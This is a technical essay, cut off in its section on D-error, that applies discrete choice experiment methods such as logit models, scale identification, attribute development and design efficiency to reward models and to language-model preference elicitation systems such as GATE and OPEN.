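# Testing language-model preference elicitation with methods from discrete choice experiments

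## The choice model shared by surveys and reward models

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options whose features the researcher varies. Each feature is called an attribute, and each value it can take is called a level. Louviere and Lancsar (2009), in *Choice experiments in health*, give the example of diagnostic tests that differ in accuracy, price and waiting time for results, which may be hours, days or weeks. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much weight people put on each attribute, how much longer they would wait for a more accurate result, and how many of them would take up a test that does not yet exist. Transport and health economists use the method, as do market researchers, who call it choice-based conjoint analysis.

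Developers of language models do a similar task when they train an AI assistant. They show people pairs of responses, record which response each person prefers, and fit a reward model, which scores responses as those people would. A personalized reward model does this for one user. Some recent systems also use a language model to question the user. Surveys and reward models rely on nearly the same statistical model, so the tests that survey researchers have built for their own measurements may also be useful for reward models.

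### A small experiment on AI responses

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant why bread rises. The response can be short or long, and plain or technical. These two attributes have two levels each, so there are four possible responses. In a choice task, Ana sees one of the six possible pairs of responses and says which response she would rather have.

A language model can write the responses to match chosen attributes. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents a survey platform in which the researcher specifies the attribute levels, a language model turns each combination into a text of three to five sentences, and participants choose between the texts. The platform allows up to six attributes with up to four levels each, which gives as many as 4,096 combinations. That is far more than anyone could read, so a real experiment always uses a small selection, but Ana's case is small enough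 to show all the combinations.

### From utility to a probability

Random utility theory assumes that Ana attaches some utility to each response and picks the response with the highest. Nobody else can observe these utilities. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, split the utility of option $i$ for person $n$ into two parts:

$$U_{in} = V_{in} + \varepsilon_{in}$$

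The systematic part $V$ is what the attributes explain. In the simplest version it is a sum of attributes times preference weights. For Ana,

$$V = \beta_{\text{short}}\,x_{\text{short}} + \beta_{\text{plain}}\,x_{\text{plain}}$$

where $x_{\text{short}}$ is 1 for a short response and 0 for a long one, and $x_{\text{plain}}$ is 1 for a plain response and 0 for a technical one. The random part $\varepsilon$ covers whatever the researcher left out, such as a good analogy in one of the texts. It also covers Ana's own wavering, since psychologists in this tradition treat people as imperfect measuring devices who may answer the same question differently on another day.

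Because of the random part, the researcher can predict only the probability of a choice, and that probability depends on the distribution of the errors. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who proposed the theory in 1927, worked with normal errors. With more than two options these give no closed formula, and Louviere and his co-authors blame this for the slow growth of practical models. The economist Daniel McFadden later assumed independent errors from the Gumbel distribution, which looks much like the normal but is slightly lopsided. The probability of choosing option $i$ then takes a simple form, the multinomial logit:

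$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

Suppose Ana's weights are 1.2 for short and 0.4 for plain. The four systematic utilities are then 1.6 for short and plain, 1.2 for short and technical, 0.4 for long and plain, and 0 for long and technical. Their exponentials are 4.95, 3.32, 1.49 and 1.00, which sum to 10.76. If Ana saw all four responses at once, she would pick the short plain one 46% of the time, the short technical one 31%, the long plain one 14% and the long technical one 9%.

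With two options, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{V_A}$ leaves only the difference between the utilities:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

Take the short technical response against the long plain one. The difference is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, $e^{-0.8}$ is 0.449, and 1/1.449 is 0.69. Ana chooses the short technical response 69% of the time. The six possible pairs give four different probabilities:

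| Choice task | Difference in utility | Ana picks the option named first |
|---|---|---|
| Short against long, same style | 1.2 | 77% |
| Plain against technical, same length | 0.4 | 60% |
| Short and plain against long and technical | 1.6 | 83% |
| Short and technical against long and plain | 0.8 | 69% |

Only the task in the last row makes Ana give up something she likes in order to get something else she likes.

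Discrete choice experiments grew out of psychology, marketing and transport economics. In 1931 Thurstone asked people how many pairs of shoes would make up for having six hats instead of eight. Economists in the audience, including Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch, doubted that such answers could predict what people do in markets, and Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019) recount in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* that demand analysts made no systematic use of stated preferences for the next 40 years. Meanwhile, mathematical psychologists developed conjoint measurement, a theory of when a ranking of bundles behaves as if people had combined separate values for the parts, and market researchers turned it into conjoint analysis in the 1970s. In transport, McFadden's group used logit models to forecast that the new BART railway around San Francisco would carry 6.3% of work trips.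 The official forecast was about 15%, and the observed figure in 1975 was 6.2%, though McFadden concedes in Access Magazine that the group was partly "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated how far people would walk to a station. Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined these approaches in 1983, using experimental design to construct the choice tasks and logit models to analyse the answers, and the method reached health economics in 1990. Louviere, Flynn and Carson reject the name "conjoint" for choice experiments because conjoint measurement is a theory about numbers and does not describe how people choose, but Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train still use it.

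### The same formula in a reward model

The two-option formula is also the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of analysing paired comparisons. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give the shortest derivation. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, so the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ is

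$$P(y \text{ over } y') = F\!\left(\frac{u(y) - u(y')}{\tau}\right), \qquad F(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $\tau$ measures the spread of the errors. They then set $\tau$ to 1, as nearly everyone does.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fitting a language model to what people prefer, uses a reward model. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers fit the reward model to these comparisons by finding the rewards that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit and the reward model's training loss as maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model.

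Reward models correspond most closely to survey choice models when the reward is linear. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the reward as $r(x,y) = \eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\phi$ is a list of numbers that a language model computes from both, and $\eta$ is a list of weights. Training then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' values of $\phi$. If $\phi$ held only Ana's two codes, short and plain, this would be the standard analysis of her choice experiment.

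In practice $\phi$ is much longer. For the language model LLaMA 7B it has 4,096 entries, and none of them has to correspond to anything a person could name. Developers usually adjust the features along with the weights during training. The comparisons differ too. In an example that Liu and his co-authors take from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models, a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the longer answer, but the two answers differ in accuracy, length and caution, so this choice alone cannot show which of the three mattered. A choice experiment would vary them separately.

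### What the error scale hides

The spread of the errors drops out of the formula once it has the value 1, and it is easy to forget that it was ever there. Choice modellers usually write it the other way up, as a scale $\mu$ that grows as the errors shrink:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\mu V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu V_j}}$$

Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* works out what happens at extreme values of $\mu$. As $\mu$ falls towards zero, every option becomes equally likely, whatever its attributes. As $\mu$ grows without limit, the person always takes the best option. In between, $\mu$ appears only as a multiplier of the weights, so choices determine the products $\mu\beta_{\text{short}}$ and $\mu\beta_{\text{plain}}$ but not $\mu$ and the weights separately. Analysts set $\mu$ to 1 and report the products as if they were the weights.

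Two more users, Ben and Carla, show how weak preferences can be confused with noisy answers. Ben barely cares how the assistant writes. His weights are 0.12 for short and 0.04 for plain, a tenth of Ana's, and his errors have the same spread as hers. Carla has exactly Ana's weights but answers the survey while watching television, and her errors are ten times as widely spread, so $\mu$ is 0.1. Multiplying the weights by $\mu$ gives the same products for Ben and Carla, so both choose the short technical response over the long plain one 52% of the time, and more choice tasks under the same conditions would not tell them apart. Yet a long response would barely bother Ben, while Carla would mind it as much as Ana does. The ratio of the two weights can still be estimated because the scale cancels, and all three users care three times as much about length as about style. For Ben and Carla, however,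 estimating that ratio well would take a great many answers because both products are close to zero.

Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even when we cannot estimate it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a particular setting. If Carla pays full attention when she uses the assistant for real work, a model fitted to the survey she answered while distracted will understate how firmly she prefers short responses.

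Carelessness is only one possible cause of a small scale. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define scale differences between people as differences in how strongly factors outside the model influence their choices, relative to the factors inside it. Carla might be paying close attention to something the researcher never varied, such as whether the response gives a source. Her choices would look as random as careless ones, and the fitted weights for length and style would be just as small.

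Choice modellers have tried to estimate scale and taste separately. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig and colleagues (2010) examined the argument that much of the variation between consumers is purely in scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others, by comparing models with and without scale variation on ten datasets. Hess and Train reply that a better fit cannot establish whether the variation is in scale or taste. The scale parameter in such a model captures anything that makes a person's weights rise or fall together, and some of that is real taste. In one energy study, for example, households that responded strongly to rebates also responded strongly to cheap loans. Hess and Train's position is stronger because it follows from the algebra, so no amount of choice data could overturn it. The health-preference study *Guidance or Misdirection?* also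 models scale and taste separately, and relates scale to respondents' characteristics and the feedback they received. This adds information from outside the choices, but the separation still depends on the model's assumptions.

Researchers working on reward models have met the same problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise differ from response to response and proves that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify both the reward and the noise. Its remedy is to collect judgments of each response against two fixed standards. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds defaults, which are leanings towards one option that do not come from its reward. For any set of rewards and any degree of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Ana's 69%, for example, corresponds to log-odds of 0.8 for the short technical response.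 She might actually prefer the long plain one by 0.8 but have a leaning of 1.6 towards whichever response appears first on the screen, which was the short one. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same sort would not expose this, but randomizing the screen order would in this case, because position would no longer depend on content.

### One person's weights

Most reward models pool the answers of many annotators into one score, and pooling can fail even when every annotator is consistent. Dong and colleagues consider three responses where the pooled probability is two thirds for preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each comparison has log-odds of log 2, so the three add up to 3 log 2. No single score can fit all three comparisons, because the differences in reward around the cycle must add up to zero.

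Some models allow for limited differences between people by giving each annotator a personal multiplier on a shared reward. Liu and his co-authors describe several such models, in which the multiplier is called the annotator's rationality or reliability. This multiplier is the same scale $\mu$ as before, so Hess and Train's objection applies directly. A low value may mean that the annotator is unreliable or that they care about other things.

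A personalized reward model gives each person a separate set of weights. In its general linear form,

$$r_n(x,y) = w_n^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi$ describes the response and $w_n$ is the weight vector of person $n$. Ana's vector is (1.2, 0.4). A user who likes long technical responses would have two negative numbers. With thousands of features and a few dozen answers per person, nobody can estimate $w_n$ from that person's choices alone, so every practical method borrows from other people. One model in Liu and colleagues' survey computes the weights as $w_n = \Theta^{\top}v_n$, where $v_n$ holds information about the person and $\Theta$ is a matrix of low rank, which means that a small number of underlying patterns of taste generate everyone's weights.

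Choice modellers have used the hierarchical Bayes model for the same purpose since the 1990s. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) sets out the usual version. Each person's weights are drawn from a population distribution, $\beta_n \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu^{\text{pop}}, \Sigma^{\text{pop}})$, where $\mu^{\text{pop}}$ is the average weight vector (unrelated to the scale $\mu$) and $\Sigma^{\text{pop}}$ describes how weights vary and correlate across people. The analyst estimates this distribution from earlier respondents and uses it as the prior, or starting belief, about a new person. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the logit probability of that person's choices.

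Suppose 80% of a population have a weight of 1.2 on short responses and the other 20% have a weight of −1.2. A new user chooses a long response over a short one in the same style. People who like long responses make this choice 77% of the time and people who like short ones make it 23% of the time, so the probability that the new user likes long responses rises from 20% to 45%. It rises to 73% after a second such choice and 90% after a third. The estimate still depends substantially on the population after one choice, but mostly on the user's own choices after three.

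Hierarchical Bayes needs earlier respondents who faced a comparable choice, and a new product has none. Arcanjo and colleagues use a language model to supply the prior instead. For instance, given a description of a Swiss commuter, the model estimates how many francs the commuter would pay to save an hour. The method converts this estimate into logit weights, then updates them with the commuter's real choices. The prior performed about as well as a survey of six to forty people, depending on the dataset, as measured by log-loss, which gives worse scores to confident wrong predictions.

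### Interviewer, stand-in or subject

Language models have three roles in preference research. As an interviewer, a language model chooses or words the questions, interprets the answers, or both, while a real person makes the choices. For example, the OPEN system, which Arcanjo and colleagues discuss, combines a language model with Bayesian experimental design to select informative questions.

A language model can act as a simulated respondent, answering the survey in place of people, often with a profile of the person it should imitate. Arcanjo and colleagues say there is mixed evidence on how faithful these simulations are. The model can also be the subject of the study, in which case researchers treat its choices as evidence of its own preferences, for example over the kinds of task it carries out.

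These cases are easy to confuse because the same logit formula can be fitted to the data in each, but they differ in whose choices the data record. If a simulated Ana gives the same answer twice, that describes the simulation, and the real Ana may still waver. The subject here is the language model as interviewer and the prediction of a real person's choices, as in the commuter example. Unlike a stand-in for Ana, a prediction leaves the choice to her, and her choice shows whether the prediction was right.

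Survey researchers check such measurements with four kinds of tests. Measures of design efficiency show how precisely researchers can estimate the weights from a given set of questions. Analyses of attribute non-attendance test whether people ignored some of the attributes when choosing. Tests of internal validity check whether a person's answers are consistent, either by repeating a question or by offering an option that is worse on some attribute and better on none. Holdout prediction measures how well the fitted model predicts choices that were left out of the fit.

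## How language models ask about preferences, and where the attributes come from

All four kinds of tests require a list of attributes and written questions about them. In a conventional choice experiment, researchers prepare both before the survey starts, usually after talking to people like those they plan to survey. A language model conducting the elicitation can produce a list in seconds, or ask its questions without one. How the list is made determines which tests are possible later and how much their results mean.

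### GATE: a conversation instead of a list

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a short description of a domain and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative but easy to answer. In one version, GPT-4 asked open questions, for example about the person's hobbies. In another, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health. In a third, it made up test cases for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. After five minutes, the questions stopped and the person judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 then estimated from the transcript how likely the person was to say yes to each one.

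The experiment covered three domains: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses software should accept as valid. It had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of domain and method. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. In the article domain, two further groups labelled existing news articles, which the researchers either drew at random or chose for variety.

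Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer, and by how quickly this probability rose over the five minutes. On the second measure, GPT-4's questions did better than the written paragraphs in seven of ten settings. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains, although the groups were too small to establish the difference for moral judgments. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

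In the email domain, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information about the person. The difference may be noise, but some participants had described rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

GATE produces a transcript and a set of predictions. It has no attributes or preference weights, so a researcher can't check how precisely it estimates Ana's weight on short responses, or whether she ignored style when she answered. Of the four tests, only holdout prediction applies to GATE without changes.

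### OPEN: ten features and a choice model

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) kept GPT-4 as the interviewer but tracked the person's preferences with an explicit choice model. Their system, OPEN, starts with a description of the domain, here news recommendation. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.

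Each feature's weight has a normal prior centred on zero, so the system starts with no assumption about whether Ana likes or dislikes science. The ranking sets only the prior's spread, which shrinks by a fixed step with each place down the list, on the reasoning that people probably differ more on the important features.

Each option in a question has two of the ten features, which makes 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs. OPEN calculates how much an answer to each pair should reduce uncertainty about the weights (the expected information gain) and selects the pair with the highest value. GPT-4 then puts the pair into words and writes an example article for each option.

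A particle filter holds many candidate sets of weights, each a possible description of Ana's preferences, and updates them after each answer. Suppose she picks an article on science and health over one on politics and sport. A candidate that gave this choice a probability of 0.8 then counts four times as much as one that gave it 0.2. The filter fits a normal distribution to the reweighted candidates and draws new candidates from it. To predict her choice between two real articles, GPT-4 first codes both on the ten features. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a probability for each candidate, and the prediction is the average of these probabilities.

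Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs, which the researchers had made from New York Times headlines and opening lines. The six conditions separate the parts of the system:

| Questions | Prediction | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by information gain, worded by GPT-4 | Choice model | 44 |
| Pairs chosen by information gain, worded by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 44 |
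| Pairs chosen by information gain, shown as raw codes | Choice model | 39 |
| Pairs chosen by GPT-4 | Choice model | 48 |
| Pairs chosen by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 41 |
| Open questions by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 39 |

The choice model's predictions improved more than GPT-4's as answers to the same questions came in. When the choice model made the predictions, pairs chosen by information gain worked better than pairs generated by GPT-4. Participants who had to decode raw feature codes in the questions expressed their preferences much less accurately.

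When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions led to far better results than either kind of pair. The full OPEN system still did best overall, but its choice model cannot use free-text answers, so it seems to miss useful information in them.

The comparison between predictors is less reliable than the comparison between ways of choosing questions. Handa and colleagues measured each predictor's gain in accuracy from its own starting point, added up over time. OPEN's prior is centred on zero, so its first predictions should be close to chance. GPT-4 might start with higher accuracy if it can guess which articles most people prefer, and it would then have less to gain. This does not affect the comparison between ways of choosing questions, because both conditions used the same choice model.

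Participants also ranked the ten features by importance. Handa and colleagues turned these rankings into weights using either linear or exponential steps, and both versions predicted the participants' choices poorly. OPEN's own ranking also predicted choices worse than its full weights did. A ranking does not show how much more one feature matters than the next. It also may not show whether a person likes a feature, since someone who avoids all political news could reasonably rank politics first. These limitations and the email example from GATE are reasons to estimate weights from choices even when a user is happy to state them.

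### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Both systems ran on GPT-4 and are now mainly of historical interest, but later systems still combine a language model with a Bayesian method for choosing questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of them, PEBOL, in which Bayesian optimization guides the questions that a language model writes. *BED-LLM* (2025) represents a person's taste in films as a paragraph of text instead of a list of features. Its questions led to better film recommendations than simple prompting did, but one language model played the users and another rated the recommendations, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

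*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) returns to explicit criteria. Its system, CAPE, first learns from data on many users how preferences on different criteria correlate, so an answer about one criterion also changes the estimates for others. This helps when the system can ask only a few questions. But CAPE asks users to state their preference on a criterion, so it relies on the kind of self-report that did badly in OPEN's ranking test.

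*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents the successor with the best evidence from real people. Its method derives features from the options themselves, whereas OPEN derives them from a description of the domain. A language model reads many pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one. It groups the reasons into themes and turns the main themes into named attributes, each with a low and a high end, such as emotionally neutral to highly emotional for films. The language model then compares options on each attribute, and a regression finds the direction in a text embedding (a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text) that best matches these comparisons. The method then has to estimate only ten weights from a person's choices, instead of 4,096.

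Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the model predicted each choice from the others. Predictions based on the named attributes were more accurate than predictions based on ten random directions in the embedding, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. Compared with a stronger baseline, the ten directions along which the options varied most, the named attributes did better for dilemmas and about equally well for films, so using named attributes did not lower accuracy.

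Some participants also saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could keep or remove each inference. This raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not help for films. The film participants nevertheless preferred the profile that included their corrections. A user's approval of a preference profile is therefore weak evidence that the profile predicts their choices.

### How choice experiments find their attributes

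*From Weights to Words* gets the reasons for choosing an option from a language model, whereas researchers who design choice experiments try to get them from people. *Developing attributes and attribute-levels for a discrete choice experiment*, a study on health insurance in rural Malawi, requires a credible attribute to be relevant to the policy, important to the people in the survey, and compatible with random utility theory. A literature review can supply candidates but may miss attributes that matter locally, so the study also calls for interviews or similar work with the population.

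Helter and Boehler (2016), in *Developing attributes for discrete choice experiments in health*, reviewed published health studies and divided attribute development into four stages. In practice, researchers mostly collect many candidate attributes and cut them down. *Preferences for implementing training program among primary care physicians* started with twelve candidates from the literature. A panel of eight experts removed four that varied too little or seemed less relevant, and the researchers then interviewed 20 people.

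Researchers have already done similar work for the answers of AI systems. *Young Adult Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Medication Counseling in China* began with published research and interviews with clinical pharmacists. The researchers then explored the needs of 15 people without medical training, consulted experts and had respondents rank the attributes. The final six included the answer's level of detail and how easy its language is to understand. *Designing Artificial Intelligence-Powered Health Care Assistants to Reach Vulnerable Populations*, a study of South African students, used a literature search and an eight-person committee to produce 13 attributes, then included them in a ranking survey. A developer who wants to personalize an assistant's answers could start from lists like these.

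The last step is a pilot, in which a small group tries out the survey. A pilot can reveal a missing attribute, but researchers often don't check for one. *Preferences of women for maternal healthcare services in low-income and middle-income countries*, a review, found that eleven studies ran a pilot but only one gave any details. *Preferences for Genetic Testing to Predict the Risk of Developing Hereditary Cancer* reviewed seven choice experiments. Six used much the same combination of literature, experts and interviews but arrived at very different attributes. Only two reported using a pilot to check whether the list was complete.

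Human attribute development is therefore an uneven standard for language models. Its advantage is that people from the population can object to the list of attributes before estimation begins. A language-model interviewer could allow this too. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Dynamic, tailorable conjoint experimental model* starts by asking participants a free-response question, because attributes that researchers fix in advance may reflect their own assumptions.

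### When a language model writes the list

The possible attributes of an AI response are almost unlimited. In *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021) proposed using stated-preference surveys to decide which language technologies to build, and counted the choice of attributes among the main difficulties. Brauner's survey platform can use a language model to suggest attributes, and Brauner treats the suggestions as brainstorming. Brauner expects them to be plausible for the topic, but says they may omit important dimensions, combine related ones, or include levels that people cannot tell apart.

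Omitting an attribute, such as whether a response gives a source, can make a person's other weights look too small, as in Carla's case. It can also distort the weight of an attribute that is correlated with the missing one. If Ana cares about sources and technical responses give them more often, some of the value she puts on sources will look like a taste for technical language. More answers to the same questions would make the estimate of that weight more precise but wouldn't correct it. OPEN's list of attributes stays fixed throughout the conversation, though Handa and colleagues suggest that a future version could look for new features when its uncertainty grows.

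Overlapping attributes cause a different problem. If a language model lists both "short" and "concise", and every response in the survey has both or neither, Ana's choices determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 1.2, the weights could be 0.7 and 0.5, or 2.0 and −0.8. Both pairs give the same predictions as long as responses have both attributes or neither, but there is no basis for saying that Ana values concision more than shortness.

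Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much of the variation between options their method's attributes covered and how independent the attributes were. AI responses scored lowest of the four domains on both. The fifteen attributes for AI responses, which included conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, covered 6.2% of the variation in the embedding, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas and 17% for wines. Independence runs from 0 for an attribute that the others make redundant to 1 for one unrelated to them. It averaged 0.540 for AI responses and at least 0.835 in the other domains, so the other attributes accounted for about 46% of the variation in an attribute of AI responses, on average.

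The overlap is a clear reason to be cautious in interpreting the weights. The low coverage is harder to judge, because much of the variation between responses may be in things nobody cares about, and an attribute that accounts for little variation could still decide many choices. The experiments with real participants did not include AI responses, so there is no direct evidence on how well these fifteen attributes predict people's choices.

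A list can also include attributes that matter to nobody, and with few answers, these can easily appear to matter by chance. Suppose one of the two responses in each task, picked at random, contains bullet points. Over five tasks, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the bullet points will appear every time in the response Ana chose, or every time in the one she rejected. With ten unrelated attributes of this kind, there is a 48% chance that at least one will show such a pattern.

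*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with irrelevant features in robotics. In one simulation, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person, and the candidate features also include unrelated objects, such as an apple and a fork. A language model estimates from the task description how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, and the prior pulls the weights of features that are probably irrelevant towards zero. This seems sensible for an apple on a table, but for AI responses it could erase an unusual preference, such as a strong dislike of exclamation marks. The simulations cannot show how serious such a mistake would be, because the true weight of every distracting object was zero.

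Developers can also learn the attributes from many people's choices and have a language model name them afterwards, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) does. Attributes learned this way are more likely to matter to at least some people, but their names are guesses about what the attributes represent.

### The text the user reads

Even a good list of attributes describes only the responses the researcher intended. In Brauner's platform, GenerativeConjoint, a language model writes the texts from the researcher's base prompt, which sets the content and style, and a list of attribute levels. A level can include a hint that only the model receives. Participants might know a screen as having "high brightness", for example, while the hint gives the brightness in nits and mentions use in sunlight. In its visual mode, the platform sends a similar prompt to an image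 model, and participants choose between the pictures without any text.

Brauner tried the visual mode with 55 people, who made 440 choices between drawings of care robots. The robots differed in size, design style, means of movement and the room they were in. Size had the most influence on the choices, at 41% of the total importance. The room accounted for about 15%, and the bedroom was the most popular. It is unclear whether participants wanted a robot in the bedroom or just found the bedroom drawings more appealing.

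GenerativeConjoint makes one text or picture per combination and shows the same one to everybody, so an odd phrase affects all participants and its effect does not average out. The platform has no automatic check that a text matches its intended levels, so researchers have to read the texts and regenerate the bad ones. OPEN has a similar gap. It codes the real news articles before predicting choices between them, but when it learns from Ana's answers, it treats the example articles GPT-4 wrote as having exactly the requested features.

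When language models are asked to change one property of a text, they often change others too. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. When they asked Llama 3.3 to make text harder to read, it also made the text more formal. One of their scores runs from 0, when a text changes only in the requested direction, to 1, when all of the change is in other directions. The best model had a median of 0.718. Telling a model to change nothing else did not solve the problem. These models are old as of late 2026, and current ones may do better, but the larger and newer models in the study scored only a little better than the smaller and older ones.

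To separate difficulty from formality, for example, a choice experiment needs some texts that are difficult and informal. Models handled combinations like this, which go against the usual pattern, worst. Llama 3.3 missed its targets by more on such requests (an error of 0.535) than on requests that followed the pattern (0.404).

Ana's case shows how this affects the weights. Suppose a short response should have 60 words and a long one 160, and each extra word lowers her utility by 0.012, so the two lengths differ by the usual 1.2 in utility. Suppose also that the language model writes plain responses at the intended length but makes every technical response 50 words too long.

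| Intended response | Intended words | Actual words | Utility as intended | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 60 | 60 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Short and technical | 60 | 110 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Long and plain | 160 | 160 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Long and technical | 160 | 210 | 0 | −0.6 |

An analyst who uses the intended attributes will find a weight of 1.2 for short, which is correct, and 1.0 for plain, which should be 0.4. The other 0.6 comes from Ana's dislike of the 50 extra words. These weights fit her choices perfectly and would also predict holdout tasks that use the same texts. The error appears only when an assistant learns to write a technical response in 60 words. The model predicts that Ana will choose a plain response of the same length over it 73% of the time, but she does so only 60%.

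Researchers can fix this by coding the finished texts and analysing the coded attributes. With actual word counts in place of "short" and "long", the same choices give the correct estimates of −0.012 per word and 0.4 for plain style. This works because length also varies within each style. If the survey had used only short responses, every technical text would have been 50 words longer than every plain one, and no analysis could have separated the effects of length and style. Researchers therefore also need to code the texts before the survey, while they can still replace them. Chang and colleagues found that the closest of four attempts by a small model came nearer to the target than a single attempt by any larger model. Brauner suggests using several texts per combination and distributing them at random among participants, which would also let researchers measure how much the particular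 wording matters.

Coding needs to be independent of the writing. Word counts are objective, but rating how technical a text is requires judgment. If the coder knows the intended level, or is a language model that tends to rate longer texts as more technical, the original confusion can return through the codes. *From Weights to Words* correctly scores the options after they are written, but it uses the same language model to invent the attributes and do the scoring. Having people rate a sample without knowing the intended levels would show whether the model's scores can be trusted.

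*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers another correction, designed for measuring what a reward model responds to. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of the first letter on the reward, which should be close to zero. When they compared each review with a GPT-4o rewrite that changed the first letter, vowels appeared to lower the reward, because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to change the first letter back, and compared the two rewrites. Neither had typos, and the false effect disappeared. On real reward models, simply comparing long responses with short ones gave much larger estimates of length's effect than this double rewriting did.

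Double rewriting cancels out changes that GPT-4o makes in both directions, such as correcting typos. It assumes that unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Ana's technical texts break this assumption, because making a text technical adds 50 words and making it plain again would presumably remove them. The two versions would still differ in length, and a researcher could detect this only by measuring the texts.

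## How much information a set of questions carries

A researcher who has coded the options in each question can calculate how precisely the answers will reveal a person's weights. The calculation requires the codes and a guess at the weights, but no answers, so survey designers use it to choose questions in advance. It also works on questions a language model has already asked.

### What one answer adds

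Suppose a question offers options A and B. Let $d$ be the list of attribute differences (A's codes minus B's), and let $y$ be 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B. In the two-option logit, the probability of A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta^{\top}d})$, and the log-likelihood of the answer is

$$\ell(\beta) = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Its first derivative with respect to the weights is $(y-p)\,d$. Its second derivative is $-p(1-p)\,dd^{\top}$, where $dd^{\top}$ is the table of all products of two entries of $d$. The second derivative describes how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. It does not contain $y$, which is why the calculation can come before the answer. Adding up the tasks and changing the sign gives the information matrix:

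$$I(\beta) = \sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\,d_t d_t^{\top}$$

With enough answers, the inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the formula to select comparisons for training reward models. *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (Mao and Kessels, 2026) uses a version that allows more than two options.

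A question is informative if its options differ a lot and the person's choice is hard to predict. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to choose either option, 0.09 when they have a 90% chance of choosing one of them, and 0.01 when that chance is 99%. Shen and her co-authors compare a very predictable question to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

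These two requirements often conflict. Ana's utility falls by 0.012 with each extra word, so if two responses differ by 20 words, she picks the shorter one 56% of the time. This is close to an even choice, but the information about her weight per word is only 99 because the difference is small. When the responses differ by 600 words, she picks the shorter one 99.9% of the time and the information is 268. The best difference is about 200 words, where she picks the shorter one 92% of the time and the information is about 3,050.

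### D-error

To compare two sets of questions, researchers usually reduce the information matrix to one number. The most common choice is the D-error, which for $k$ weights is

$$\text{D-error} = \det\big(I(\beta)\big)^{-1/k}$$

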